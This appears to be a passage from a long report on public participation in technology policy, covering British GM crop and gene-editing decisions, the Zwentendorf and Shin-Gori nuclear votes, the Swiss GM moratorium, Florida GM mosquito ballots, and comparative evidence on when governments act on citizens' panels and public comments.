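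Three weeks later, on 31 March, Bayer CropScience (2004), which owned the maize variety, Chardon LL, announced that it would stop trying to sell it in Britain. The company complained that the government had still not specified its conditions, and that another open-ended delay would make the five-year-old variety unprofitable. A spokesman told eFeedLink (2004), a trade news site, that the unsettled questions included how far the maize had to be from other crops and who would pay for contamination. He added that British demand for maize as feed was "very limited". According to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, the government now thought farmers were unlikely to grow GM crops in Britain for the foreseeable future.

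### What kept the crops out

The debate's participants got most of what they wanted, since nobody grew GM crops commercially in Britain, but the debate itself probably did little to bring this about. The trials are enough to explain why ministers refused beet and oilseed rape. ACRE's advice gave ministers a reason that European law recognised, and they would very likely have followed it even if *GM Nation?* had never taken place. On maize, where scientific advice and public opinion differed, ministers followed the advice. Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence on policy to be minor, and found no clear sign of its results in the decisions that followed.

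The strongest argument that the debate had an effect is that it may have made ministers set stricter conditions for growing GM crops. Beckett promised legally backed rules to keep GM and ordinary crops apart, and said the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for farmers who lost money. Bayer blamed unsettled conditions like these for its withdrawal, so if the debate made ministers stricter, it helped to stop the maize. But the biotechnology commission had separately recommended the rules on keeping crops apart, and the restrictions on how farmers could manage the maize came from ACRE's advice, so it is hard to find a condition that depended on the debate.

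Campaigners and retailers had a larger effect, mostly by causing delay. Mason (2004) reported in the Financial Times that Bayer had developed Chardon LL for approval in 1999, and that it lost its edge over rival varieties as the controversy slowed its introduction. Without the newspaper campaigns and the moratorium, farmers might have been sowing it well before anyone proposed a debate. More delay was likely because the maize still needed a place on the seed list, and campaigners quoted in FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004) expected the Welsh and Scottish governments to be reluctant to agree to it.

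The supermarkets' boycott probably mattered less for Chardon LL maize than for GM crops that people would eat directly. Cattle would have eaten the maize, and British farm animals were already eating imported GM soya. The boycott removed most of the commercial reward for growing GM food crops, and Beckett conceded in 2004 that there was little, if any, demand for GM produce.

Chardon LL was not on sale to farmers anywhere else in the EU either, so whatever kept it out of British fields also affected countries that had no *GM Nation?* debate. Activism could also have weakened the case against GM crops. Beckett pointed out that if activists had succeeded in destroying the farm trials, the government would have had no evidence for refusing the beet and the oilseed rape.

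### Gene editing: the question returns in 2021

Gene editing changes an organism's existing DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited organisms fell under the same rules as GM ones. Britain then left the EU, and in January 2021 the environment ministry, Defra, proposed exempting organisms in England from these rules if traditional breeding could have produced the same genetic changes. It invited comments for ten weeks.

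Defra's *Summary of responses to a consultation on the regulation of genetic technologies* (2021) reports 6,440 responses, at least 3,904 of them from six organised campaigns. Defra based its percentages on the 3,083 people and organisations that answered online.

| Who responded online | Number | Keep regulating as GM | Stop regulating as GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2,750 | 88% | 12% |
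| Businesses | 198 | 64% | 35% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 100 | 48% | 48% |
| Academic institutions | 24 | 38% | 58% |
| Public sector bodies | 11 | 27% | 55% |

Campaigns accounted for 866 of the online responses. Even if all of those came from individuals who wanted to keep the rules, about 82% of the remaining individuals wanted the same, so self-selection explains the result among individuals better than the campaigns do. Defra warned that the findings might not reflect the wider population. The majorities in favour of change are also fragile because they come from so few respondents: 14 academic institutions (58%) and six public bodies (55%). The consultation had no balanced group that studied the question, like the 77 people in 2003, so the ministry could not tell how far such a group would have agreed with either side.

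The government went ahead in September 2021. In Defra's *Genetic technologies regulation* (2021), ministers argued that the consultation had produced no new scientific evidence for treating gene-edited organisms as GM. ACRE had advised that a gene-edited plant was no riskier than the same plant bred traditionally. Ministers also wanted crops that needed less pesticide and coped better with climate change, and saw a commercial opportunity in lighter rules than the EU's. The Royal Society (2021) welcomed the review but wanted regulators to judge every new organism by its traits, whatever method had produced it.

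Critics thought ministers had not listened, a complaint quoted in the Organic Research Centre's *Defra unveils ‘plans to unlock power of gene editing’*. Campaigners cited in GMWatch's *New report fills in the blanks in DEFRA's plans* accused Defra of ignoring both public opinion and expertise. The government has the better argument on safety, because a count of responses can't show whether a plant is dangerous. But 93% of individual respondents said there were other issues to consider, such as accountability, ownership and whether shoppers could tell what they were buying, and ACRE's advice on risk could not settle these. Defra partly accepted this and promised to explore labelling. It also kept the existing rules for gene-edited animals while it considered the ethical objections.

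Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023. "Precision bred" is the legal name for organisms made with modern biotechnology whose changes could also have come from traditional breeding. The detailed regulations came into force in November 2025, and so far they apply only to plants in England (*Precision breeding register*, UK government, 2025). Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute, has since sown the first trial under the new system, using the oilseed crop camelina (*Rothamsted Research Drills First Precision-Bred Crop in Historic Field Trial*, ISAAA, 2026). In July 2026 the government confirmed the precision-bred status of a wheat plant after its developer submitted a marketing notice (*Precision bred organism marketing notice*, Defra, 2026).

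The regulations did not require labels on gene-edited food. The campaign group Beyond GM, two organic farmers and a food writer took the government to court, arguing that organic growers and shoppers could no longer avoid these products. They won in the High Court in June 2026 (*Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State*, 2026). The judge found that officials had wrongly advised the minister about his powers to require labelling and traceability (Case, *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*, 2026). The minister might have chosen differently if he had been properly advised.

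The victory has not yet changed the policy. On 23 June a farming minister eleven days into the job decided to keep the rules without mandatory labelling. GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid to prevent unlawful GMO regulations*, a campaigners' account based on documents from the case, describes a meeting of about 15 minutes with officials and an urgent request for a decision. Defra says it told the minister to accept the judgment and reconsider labelling with an open mind. Beyond GM has challenged the minister's decision in a second case. In the first, the court was due to consider in November whether to strike down the regulations (Case, 2026, *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*).

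Unlike the respondents of 2021, the claimants forced a minister to retake the labelling decision. Their case came while the government was asking the EU to let England keep its own gene-editing rules under a new food trade agreement. Clarke (2026), in *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk*, reported that the judgment could weaken the British negotiators' position. Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, explains that the agreement lets England keep its system until 2028. The system's future after that is uncertain because the EU is introducing a more restrictive framework. If England has to adopt that framework, the trade deal will restore some of the controls that most respondents in 2021 asked ministers to keep.

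## Stopping or limiting a technology already built or approved

Late in a technology's development, the public may only be able to accept or reject it. Rejection can be powerful unless the money already spent makes it impossible in practice. Four cases test whether past spending has that effect. Austrians voted on a finished nuclear plant, South Koreans on two reactors under construction, the Swiss on crops already grown abroad, and residents of the Florida Keys on a mosquito trial that federal regulators had approved.

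### Austria: a finished nuclear plant

Austria's main parties, unions and employers agreed in the 1960s to introduce nuclear power. Construction began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres from Vienna. Florian Bayer reports in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that in the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant and more than 30% were indifferent. Protest spread across the country from 1975. The government followed the deficit model, which attributes opposition to a lack of knowledge, and held public information evenings, but opponents filled the halls and challenged the experts in front of the press.

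By 1978 Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant was ready and its fuel had arrived. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for opening it. The conservatives supported nuclear power in principle but said the safety questions were still open, partly because they wanted an issue for the next election. Kreisky had the votes in parliament to go ahead alone but called a referendum instead. He could do so because a parliamentary majority controls access to nearly all Austrian referendums (Forum Politische Bildung, *Volksabstimmung Zwentendorf*, 1998).

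On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of Austrian voters rejected a bill that would have let the nuclear plant start operating. Polls had predicted a clear Yes. The margin was 29,469 votes, so the plant would have opened if 15,000 opponents had changed sides. The result overruled the governing party, the unions and the employers' associations (Pelinka, 1983, *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*).

Bayer thinks the People's Party probably decided the result by not asking its supporters to vote Yes, because many who favoured nuclear power stayed at home. Kreisky had also hinted at resigning after a defeat, and many Austrians believe conservatives voted No to get rid of him. An anti-nuclear campaigner disputes this explanation in PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, citing a 1980 poll in which 52.5% still opposed the plant. Kreisky had won another election by then, so opposition wasn't just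 about him. But the same poll found a narrow majority for opening the plant among people certain to vote.

The referendum defeated only the bill, and parliament could have passed another. Instead, all parties agreed in December on a law (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1978) that prohibited building new nuclear power stations and opening existing ones. The two big parties also said that only another referendum could reverse the decision.

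Austrians came close to holding a second referendum. In 1980 the unions led a petition to repeal the ban, and public opinion moved towards nuclear power in the following years. In March 1985 the Social Democrats' motion for a second vote passed 91 to 90 but fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Under a simple majority rule, Austrians would have voted again and might well have opened the plant. The Chernobyl disaster a year later ended the argument within days, and in 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution.

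Bayer argues that the protest movement faded after the vote and that party rivalry kept the ban in place until Chernobyl. This is convincing, but the referendum still mattered, because without it nobody would have thought that starting a finished power station required a second referendum and a two-thirds majority in parliament.

The rejected plant had cost 5.2 billion schillings (almost €380 million) to build, according to Jungle World. Maintenance and winding up the company brought the total to 14 billion schillings (€1.02 billion), according to *After the referendum*, a page on NPP Zwentendorf's website. Part of the added cost came from keeping the plant usable for years while politicians argued.

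The company that owned the plant claimed about 7.2 billion schillings in compensation. The Constitutional Court upheld the ban, which it considered only a partial limit on ways of producing energy (VfGH, 1983). A lower court had already pointed out that the company had no operating licence, so the ban had not taken away a right to run the plant. In another ruling, the Constitutional Court found that the loss fell entirely on public bodies, which parliament had no duty to compensate (JUSLINE). This made refusing compensation easier to defend than it would have been with private investors.

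### South Korea: two reactors under construction

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to halt Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two large reactors near Ulsan. The builders had completed 29.5% of the work and spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. Moon's government suspended construction and appointed a committee to ask citizens whether to finish or abandon the reactors. The operator expected the three-month pause to cost about 100 billion won, or about 6% of the amount already spent, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

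The committee used a deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public answers survey questions, studies and discusses the issue, and then answers again. It telephoned 20,006 people and invited 500 to take part. Participedia describes a 70-page sourcebook with two chapters by the committee, on the process and the background, and one chapter by each side. After a final three-day session in October, 471 people voted, and 59.5% chose to resume construction. Many gave a stable power supply as a reason. A majority also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power overall.

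No law required Moon to accept the result, but he had promised to respect it, according to Aju Daily. He kept the promise and asked supporters of his election pledge to accept the result too. The government was to compensate contractors for the pause in construction, and Enerdata expected work to restart by the end of November (*The construction of Shin Kori units 5 and 6 can resume again*, 2017).

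Macron made a similar promise to the French climate convention and then went ahead with 5G. Moon's promise was harder to break because he had asked the panel one question with two possible answers. It was also easier to keep, since the operator and its contractors wanted to resume work. The panel may have helped Moon out of his costly pledge to cancel the reactors. It had great influence if he would otherwise have cancelled them, but much less if he was looking for a way to back down. His decision to suspend work instead of cancelling it suggests that he had some doubts.

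The panel's wider preference for less nuclear power had a less lasting effect than its vote on the reactors. The preference fitted Moon's plan to phase out nuclear power, but his successor dropped the plan after taking office in 2022. The vote settled one decision, but acting on the wider preference depended on every later government agreeing with it.

The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the process for allowing too little time and neglecting residents near the plant. Some had become more worried about safety after an earthquake less than 50 kilometres away. A national sample contains very few of them, so their votes could hardly affect the total.

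The two nuclear cases show that the amount already spent doesn't determine the outcome. Austrians rejected a plant that was ready to run, while South Koreans chose to finish reactors that still needed 70% of the work, the opposite of what we would expect if sunk costs decided the matter.

### Switzerland: a temporary ban that keeps being renewed

Swiss campaigners can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, without the parliamentary approval needed in Austria. In November 2005, about 56% of voters, and a majority in every canton, approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops and keeping GM farm animals. By then, farmers in other countries had grown GM crops for almost a decade, but nobody grew them commercially in Switzerland.

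The result became part of the constitution, so the government could not ignore it. But it applied only until November 2010, and the government proposed a three-year extension to gain time for research, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). Parliament has kept the ban in place since then through ordinary legislation. In 2016 the government proposed confining GM crops to particular areas, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, but parliament chose to extend the ban instead.

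Parliament most recently extended the moratorium in June 2025, keeping it in force until the end of 2030. The lower house voted 153 to 42, Swissinfo reported, and nobody in the Senate voted against. Under the moratorium, researchers can still run field trials, and companies can apply to sell GM food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

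The extension before that one explicitly included newer methods such as gene editing, according to the trade association VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium*. The government has been drafting a separate law for those methods and intended to send it to parliament in early 2026. The industry association scienceindustries, which wants rules closer to the EU's, complained that the draft was so strict that it would in effect keep the new plants out of Switzerland.

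A vote that was binding for five years has therefore led to a ban of at least 25 years. Members of parliament who disagree about GM crops can still agree that it's too early to allow them, which makes a temporary ban easy to renew. But the vote only partly explains why the crops aren't grown, because farmers in neighbouring countries, which held no such referendum, grow almost none either.

### Florida: a trial that moved

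Oxitec, a British company, releases genetically modified male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes. These males don't bite, and their offspring die early, which should reduce the number of females that spread Zika and dengue. Oxitec and the local mosquito control district wanted to run a trial in Key Haven, a suburb near Key West isolated from other mosquito populations by seawater and a highway. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the trial in August 2016. Many residents objected, so the district held two nonbinding votes that November, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically modified mosquitoes*.

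According to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016), voters in Key Haven were asked whether they favoured testing the mosquitoes there to suppress an invasive species that carries disease. The question included this benefit and no risks, but 65% voted No. On a similar question put to the whole of Monroe County, 58% voted Yes. Science & Enterprise (2016) gives about 40,500 voters in the county and 643 in Key Haven, so roughly 420 people voted against the trial in Key Haven and more than 23,000 voted for it across the county.

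The mosquito control board did not have to follow either vote, but most of its members had said they would respect the voters, according to the Cayman Compass. Those voters also elected the board. Three of its five seats were on the same ballot, and one member lost a seat held for 20 years, WLRN (2016) reported. Within two weeks the board approved an agreement with Oxitec by three votes to two. *Genetically modified mosquitoes could be released in Florida Keys by spring* (Glenza, 2016) reported that the company gave up the Key Haven site. Finding another site was politically feasible because only two precincts in the county had voted against.

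The move took much longer than the few months Oxitec had hoped for. The company needed a new federal approval, and the Environmental Protection Agency later took over the case. The local board consented in August 2020, and releases began in spring 2021, four and a half years after the votes. PCT, a pest control trade magazine, listed six release sites on Cudjoe, Ramrod and Vaca Keys. Residents there had voted in 2016 only in the countywide vote. By June 2024 Oxitec and the district had completed three pilot seasons.

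Oxitec also changed the mosquito during the delay. The original strain needed a breeding colony near the site, with biting females and a supply of antibiotics. Milius reports that the debate went on so long that the company replaced that strain with one it could ship as eggs and hatch in water. The change wasn't a concession to voters, who hadn't asked for it, but they had given the company time to make it.

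### What a late decision can still change

| Effect | Example | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Zwentendorf never opened | The developer still needs permission |
| Approval | Work resumed on Shin-Gori 5 and 6 | Authorities have paused the project and will accept an answer |
| Delay | The Swiss moratorium | Politicians can agree to wait without agreeing on the technology |
| Conditions | Britain's requirements for growing GM maize | Regulators can control how people use a product without altering it |
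| Change of place | The mosquito trial left Key Haven | The technology is small enough to move |
| Redesign | Oxitec's new strain, as a by-product of delay | The developer has the time and a reason to start again |

Redesign is rare partly because authorities ask people to choose between fixed options. A ballot needs options that everyone can understand and that the authorities can carry out right away. A Korean participant who would have accepted the reactors with stronger protection against earthquakes still had to choose between finishing and abandoning them. The developer also has less reason to offer a new design after paying for the old one. At Colmar, by contrast, the local committee could redesign the trial because the scientists had not yet planted the vines.

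Conditions come closest to redesign, and they can stop a product if its owner finds them too expensive or uncertain. Delay can also stop a product. In the Keys it lasted years, and a company with less money or patience might have given up.

In all four cases, the decision came before local people used the technology. Austrians had spent billions on Zwentendorf, but no factory or household relied on its electricity, and no Swiss farmer had to give up a GM crop. These cases show that voters can overcome one source of lock-in, past investment, but not whether they can overcome habit and dependence. A technology people use every day, such as a released AI system, would be harder to withdraw.

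### The charge that voters reward fear

Critics say such votes reward fear and ignore expertise. Phil Goodman, who chaired the mosquito board, told KFF Health News (2016) that Key Haven voters had received bad information about the trial's safety. Federal scientists had reviewed the trial, and Zika was spreading in Miami at the time. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the mosquitoes were released in 2021, after the largest dengue outbreak in the Keys in a decade. A small trial in 2017 would probably not have prevented the outbreak, but it would have shown several years earlier whether the mosquitoes worked.

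Austria's decision was more expensive. Voters rejected a working power station in a referendum strongly influenced by party tactics, and a coal-fired plant at nearby Dürnrohr later replaced it. Burning coal also harmed people who had no vote.

But the public doesn't always choose the more fearful option. The Korean panel supported nuclear reactors against the president's pledge, and Monroe County supported the release of GM mosquitoes by a wide margin. In Austria, Vienna voted 55.4% Yes though it is a short drive from Zwentendorf, while Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, voted 84.4% No. People in Vorarlberg had spent years fighting a planned Swiss reactor just over the border, and the main local newspaper had campaigned against nuclear power throughout the decade. The region that had argued about nuclear power the longest was the most opposed, so its opposition is hard to explain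 as ignorance, though the newspaper's one-sided coverage may have contributed.

Experts can estimate how likely a mosquito trial is to harm someone, but they can't settle whether 643 voters should host it for the benefit of a whole county. The Key Haven vote, unlike the Korean poll, let the people nearest the project answer separately. Giving every neighbourhood a veto would make some useful projects impossible, but in the Keys, a local refusal combined with county approval led to a trial elsewhere.

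The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima are weak evidence that Austrian voters judged Zwentendorf correctly, although supporters of the vote often cite them. The Chernobyl reactor had a very different design, and many plants of Zwentendorf's generation ran for decades without a major accident. Until the two accidents, people abroad mocked Austria for building a plant before asking the public, according to *Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*. The better defence of the vote is that weighing the risks and benefits was partly a matter of judgement, and voters had as much right as the parties to make that judgement.

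The objection applies more strongly to some formats than to others. Austrian voters heard a campaign in which the chancellor's future became an issue, and they could vote without reading anything. The Korean participants had a month, a sourcebook with both sides' arguments and the chance to question experts. That process made better use of expertise, but it included only 471 people and depended on a president's promise. A government could combine the two by sending a panel's report to every voter before a binding referendum and counting separately the votes of the people who would live beside the project.

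## What predicts uptake when many cases are compared

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often public input changes a decision. People still discuss the Danish conference on food irradiation and Austria's unopened power station because a decision followed, while few people write about panels that were ignored. Some researchers have therefore collected many cases and compared their outcomes. Most have measured uptake, because leverage is much harder to observe.

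### 571 proposals in Spanish towns

In the most careful of these studies, *Cherry-picking participation* (2017), Font, Smith and colleagues followed individual proposals from 39 participation processes in ordinary local government in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. The processes took place between 2007 and 2011 and included advisory councils, strategic plans and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's budget. The researchers took at most 20 proposals from each process so that no single process with a long list would dominate the sample.

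In 2014 they checked what each town had done. They read municipal records, press reports and participants' blogs, and held 162 interviews with officials, politicians, participants and others. They left out 40 of the 611 proposals because key informants contradicted each other.

The towns had carried out 35% of the remaining 571 proposals in full. They had changed or only partly carried out about half of the rest, and had rejected or never acted on the other half. In 32 of the 39 processes, the town carried out some proposals in full but not others. Font and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a proposal, process or town mattered when the others stayed the same.

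| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and the responsible civil servants fully supported the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal came from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |
| The proposal challenged existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |

Towns were also about 20 percentage points more likely to reject an expensive proposal than a cheap one, and 15 points less likely to reject one with outside funding. They acted on more proposals from processes that had a facilitator, outside consultants and good information. The town's population, income and previous experience of participation made no detectable difference.

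Hindsight may have distorted the figures on support. The researchers collected their information three to seven years after the event, partly from interviews, and officials may well misremember having liked an idea that the town later carried out. Hindsight is less likely to explain the result on cost.

Official support also makes it harder to credit the public for successful proposals. Font and colleagues think that towns would probably have carried out many of them anyway, so a high rate of uptake is weak evidence of influence. About 22% of the 571 proposals lacked full official support, and these had an estimated 17% chance of full implementation, which comes to roughly 20 proposals. That figure doesn't measure the public's influence, since residents may also have suggested things that officials had never considered but liked at once.

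Most of the proposals were small, such as a walking trail from a castle or a business incubator. The study did not record how far each policy had developed, so its evidence on timing is indirect at best.

### Citizens' assemblies and similar panels

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) covers 289 cases of citizens' assemblies, juries and similar panels between 1986 and 2019. In most of its examples, public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations. The OECD found much less information about what the authorities did next. Chwalisz, who co-ordinated the work, wrote that authorities seemed to implement most recommendations most of the time, but that there was not enough data to say so with confidence.

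These figures don't measure how often public input succeeds in general. The OECD included a case only if a public authority had set it up and agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them. This rule leaves out Nanojury UK, the American technology forum of 2008 and every other exercise that failed because nobody had agreed to receive its report. Many details also came from members of a network that organises and promotes such panels, who were describing their own projects.

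Acceptance also overstates uptake. By this measure, President Macron took up 98% of the French climate convention's proposals, including a 5G moratorium that never took effect.

The database has since grown to 733 cases from 34 countries, according to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*. By 2023 it included 41 institutionalised cases, in which a law or settled practice provides for repeated panels, up from 22 in 2020. These may eventually give better evidence, because the same authority will receive reports on many subjects at different stages of development.

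Academic studies also have gaps. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed English-language research from before 2019 on "minipublics", small panels of lay people chosen to reflect the wider population. They screened 1,331 publications and found 131 that dealt with effects on policy. Of these, 105 discussed whether decisions matched the panel's recommendations, 128 whether politicians, officials or the wider public had considered the panel's work, and only 16 whether the panel had changed how policy was made. The review doesn't estimate how often panels succeed.

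Jacquet and Van der Does also explain why a match between advice and decision is poor evidence that the advice influenced the decision. After a deliberative poll on energy in Canada, policy followed the participants' recommendations, but a detailed study traced the decision to bargaining between politicians and interest groups.

Even deciding whether there was a match can be difficult. Jacquet and Van der Does describe the Canadian forums on animal-to-human transplants as a case with no match, although the forums' organisers advised against human trials and Health Canada approved none for years. Whether this counts as a match depends on whether government inaction counts as a decision.

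### One technology in many countries

The EU-funded project CIT-PART avoided some of these problems by studying policy on a single technology, xenotransplantation. It covered eight European countries, Canada, the European Commission and the OECD, according to CORDIS's *Participatory technology assessment*.

Only a minority of the governments had commissioned any public participation. Experts and civil servants did most of the work, and in most countries politicians played no significant role. Scientists and industry had very strong input, while animal welfare organisations had particular difficulty taking part. Participants in the debate mostly discussed the shortage of organs and national competitiveness, and said less about ethics.

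Academics organised a few public exercises themselves, and these had no impact on policy. They dealt with the same technology as the Canadian forums in roughly the same period, but Canada's health ministry had asked for the forums' advice and then acted in line with it. Canada might have been cautious anyway, but the comparison suggests that the organiser can matter even when the technology is equally undeveloped.

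### Before and after a rule is proposed

American rulemaking offers the most direct evidence on timing because an agency can receive public input on the same rule both before and after drafting it. Congress leaves many details of the law to agencies such as the Department of Transportation. The agency drafts a rule, publishes the draft for anyone to comment on, and then issues a binding version. Sometimes it also publishes a notice with questions before drafting the rule.

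People who want to influence the rule have two advantages if they act before the proposal is published. Many departments largely block private conversations with outsiders after publication, or require a public summary of them, but few such limits apply beforehand. Courts are also often critical of final rules that go beyond the proposal's scope, so the draft limits what later comments can achieve.

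In *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, Naughton, Schmid and colleagues (2009) studied almost 500 early comments on 36 transportation rules. They found that early commenters strongly influenced the rules' content and helped stop rules they opposed.

Susan Webb Yackee, who worked on that study, then looked at private conversations in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011). She tried to telephone 230 people who had sent early comments on 19 rules from seven transportation agencies. Of the 133 who took part, 126 answered the question about private contact, and 49 of those had communicated with officials outside their written comment, most of them face to face.

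Yackee's team measured influence by comparing the early notice with the later proposal (or the announcement that the agency was withdrawing the rule) and recording whether the government's planned role had grown, shrunk or stayed the same. They counted a commenter as successful if the outcome matched what the commenter had wanted. Commenters with a private contact had an estimated 82% chance of success, compared with 58% for those without one, after controlling for whether Congress had required the early notice and whether the President's budget office had reviewed the proposal.

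Private contact made a difference of 41 percentage points for withdrawn rules and 18 points for completed ones. This may mean that stopping a rule is easier than shaping it, but the 41-point figure comes from only seven rules. Commenters who believed their written comment had helped were not detectably more likely to get what they wanted.

Very few of these people were ordinary members of the public. About 84% of the respondents came from interest groups. State and federal officials accounted for 39% of those with private contacts, businesses for 31%, and everyone else, including campaign groups, unions and academics, for 31%. Government officials thought their conversations had affected the rule most, and businesses thought theirs had affected it least.

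It is less clear that the conversations caused the changes. In 68 of the 91 matches, the commenter wanted less regulation and the agency moved that way. If an agency had already lost interest in a rule, everyone who opposed it would count as successful. Officials may also have been more willing to meet people who agreed with them. Most rules don't begin with an early notice, and agencies that publish one may be unusually open to outside views.

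Comments on a published proposal can still have some effect. On rules with large economic consequences, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised, according to the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance significantly less often. The 42% can't be compared with Yackee's figures, because those concern the direction of a whole rule rather than individual issues.

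Large numbers of comments don't seem to make up for arriving late. Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood*, analysed more than 1,000 campaigns in which organisations had their supporters send the Environmental Protection Agency identical or nearly identical comments. The agency mentioned these campaigns in its replies, though less often than it mentioned other comments, and generally didn't make the changes they wanted. Similarly, organised campaigns supplied most of the responses to Britain's 2021 consultation on gene editing, and ministers went ahead anyway.

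The rulemaking studies therefore support early input, but mainly for people who already know that a rule is coming. A small group with a lobbyist in Washington is much more likely to know this than the residents the rule will affect.

### Why stage is hard to isolate

Early and late exercises usually have different organisers. Academics and civil society groups invented many of the formats. Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971, Peter Dienel developed the planning cell in Germany in the 1970s, and James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in 1988. Chwalisz recounts that governments adopted them later. Researchers are also the most likely to be curious about a technology before ministers have had to consider it.

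The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, for example, holds a yearly dialogue, usually lasting about a day, between local people and its scientists, and wants the discussions to inform its research priorities. But Sörgel, Weinberger and colleagues, who work at the institute, write in *Assessing the effectiveness of citizen participation* (2025) that it is hard to expect direct or measurable effects from a single event. They want individual scientists to keep their autonomy, so public views are only one of many influences on what the institute studies.

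Later in a technology's development, the organiser is more often a government with a decision to make. It can act on the answer, but it may already have made commitments, as France had when it authorised GM maize before holding its conference. A simple comparison of early and late exercises would therefore mix up the effect of timing with those of the organiser's power and prior commitments. The cases in earlier sections allow us to roughly separate these effects.

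| | The organiser could make the decision | The organiser could not |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The EPSRC healthcare dialogue of 2008 probably influenced what a funding call left out | Nanojury UK and the American technology forum changed no known decision |
| Late | South Korea resumed building two reactors, as its panel advised, but *GM Nation?* had little effect on British policy | The 1997 panel near Boston, held after Congress had passed its main telecommunications law, changed no known policy |

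In these cases, uptake was more closely linked to the organiser's power than to the stage of development, but a powerful organiser doesn't guarantee uptake. Seven French ministries commissioned the 2009 national nanotechnology debate fairly early in the technology's development, and it changed little. These are also a handful of documented cases, not a representative sample. Measuring the effect of stage properly would require following many early and late exercises with similar organisers and recording the failures as carefully as the successes.

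### Other explanations for uptake

**Uptake seems more likely when there is a decision date.** Participatory budgeting did well in Spain partly because the town had already committed the money. Participatory budgeting often lets residents monitor the spending, which may also explain some of its success. The Scottish Government's *Public participation in policymaking*, based on published research and interviews with specialists, stresses "policy windows", the periods when officials are working on a policy and can still change it. One interviewee described a brilliantly organised assembly whose organisers had not considered how politicians would receive its results.

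**A narrow question.** The Korean panel had to choose between finishing and abandoning two reactors, so anyone could see afterwards whether the government had followed its advice. By contrast, Jacquet and Van der Does cite a study of Europe-wide panels whose conclusions were too vague to compare with actual policies. Narrow questions may seem to work better partly because researchers can detect uptake more easily when a recommendation is precise. But vague advice also makes it easier for officials to carry on as before, as the French ministries did after the nanotechnology debate.

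**Cheap recommendations are more likely to be taken up.** The evidence here is better because Font and colleagues compared cheap and expensive proposals while allowing for other differences. The response to the 2006 East London nanotechnology panel fits this pattern, since officials took only modest steps that cost little.

**An official who wants the result.** Support inside the town hall had the largest effect in the Spanish study, but officials' reasons for support differ. Some already want a particular outcome and value a panel that agrees with them, as French civil servants did after the GM conference. Others believe in consulting the public and will listen to unwelcome advice. The Scottish Government's interviewees wanted more senior officials who were willing to listen, and warned that officials who control a process too tightly leave participants little to influence. Font and colleagues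 measured support for the proposals themselves, so their result is better evidence that officials adopt what they already like than that they follow unwelcome advice.

Font and colleagues did not measure outside pressure, so the evidence on organised outside groups comes mostly from rulemaking and single cases. These groups seem to do well when they have something the decision-maker needs. Yackee found that people with private contacts were 52% more likely than other commenters to give officials data and studies, and 62% more likely to suggest wording for the rule. American AIDS activists could offer or withhold patients' cooperation with drug trials. A campaign of identical letters mainly shows an agency how many people hold a view, which doesn't help it write a rule.

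Groups may also affect whether a change lasts. *Policy Influence*, a chapter on American public pressure campaigns, quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson's warning that an agency that owes its existence to a social movement may have to face a hostile industry alone once the movement loses interest. If this is right, a recommendation from a panel that disbands after its final session is especially vulnerable unless a lasting organisation takes it up.

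### What should count as an effect

In *Stop looking up the ladder*, a paper from the CIT-PART project, Loeber, Griessler and Versteeg (2011) argue that research on impact has looked in too few places. They say early studies looked for effects on the state, as if it were a single decision-making body, and later studies looked more widely. In their view, neither group explained how a participation exercise changes the relationships between the many arenas where people judge a technology and try to influence policy.

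To study those relationships, they borrow a theory of how political conflicts develop over time and apply it to exercises on xenotransplantation in the Netherlands and Switzerland and on genetic testing in Austria. The organisers of the Swiss exercise worked with the ministry and the national science foundation to run a panel of 28 citizens on the Danish model.

The Canadian transplant forums support their case. Jacquet and Van der Does report that researchers interviewed people connected with the forums a decade later and found that officials had learned new skills, become more favourable to deliberation and developed standard procedures for involving lay people. An evaluation limited to the decision on human trials would have missed these changes.

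The main objection to a broad definition of impact is that almost every exercise meets it. Sörgel and colleagues count contributions to people's capacities, discussions, decisions and ideas about the future. By that standard, a dialogue could do well without changing any research project. Organisers who need to justify their budgets have a reason to prefer such a definition. Sörgel and colleagues do worry about token participation, though, and want to track whether the results reach the institute's managers.

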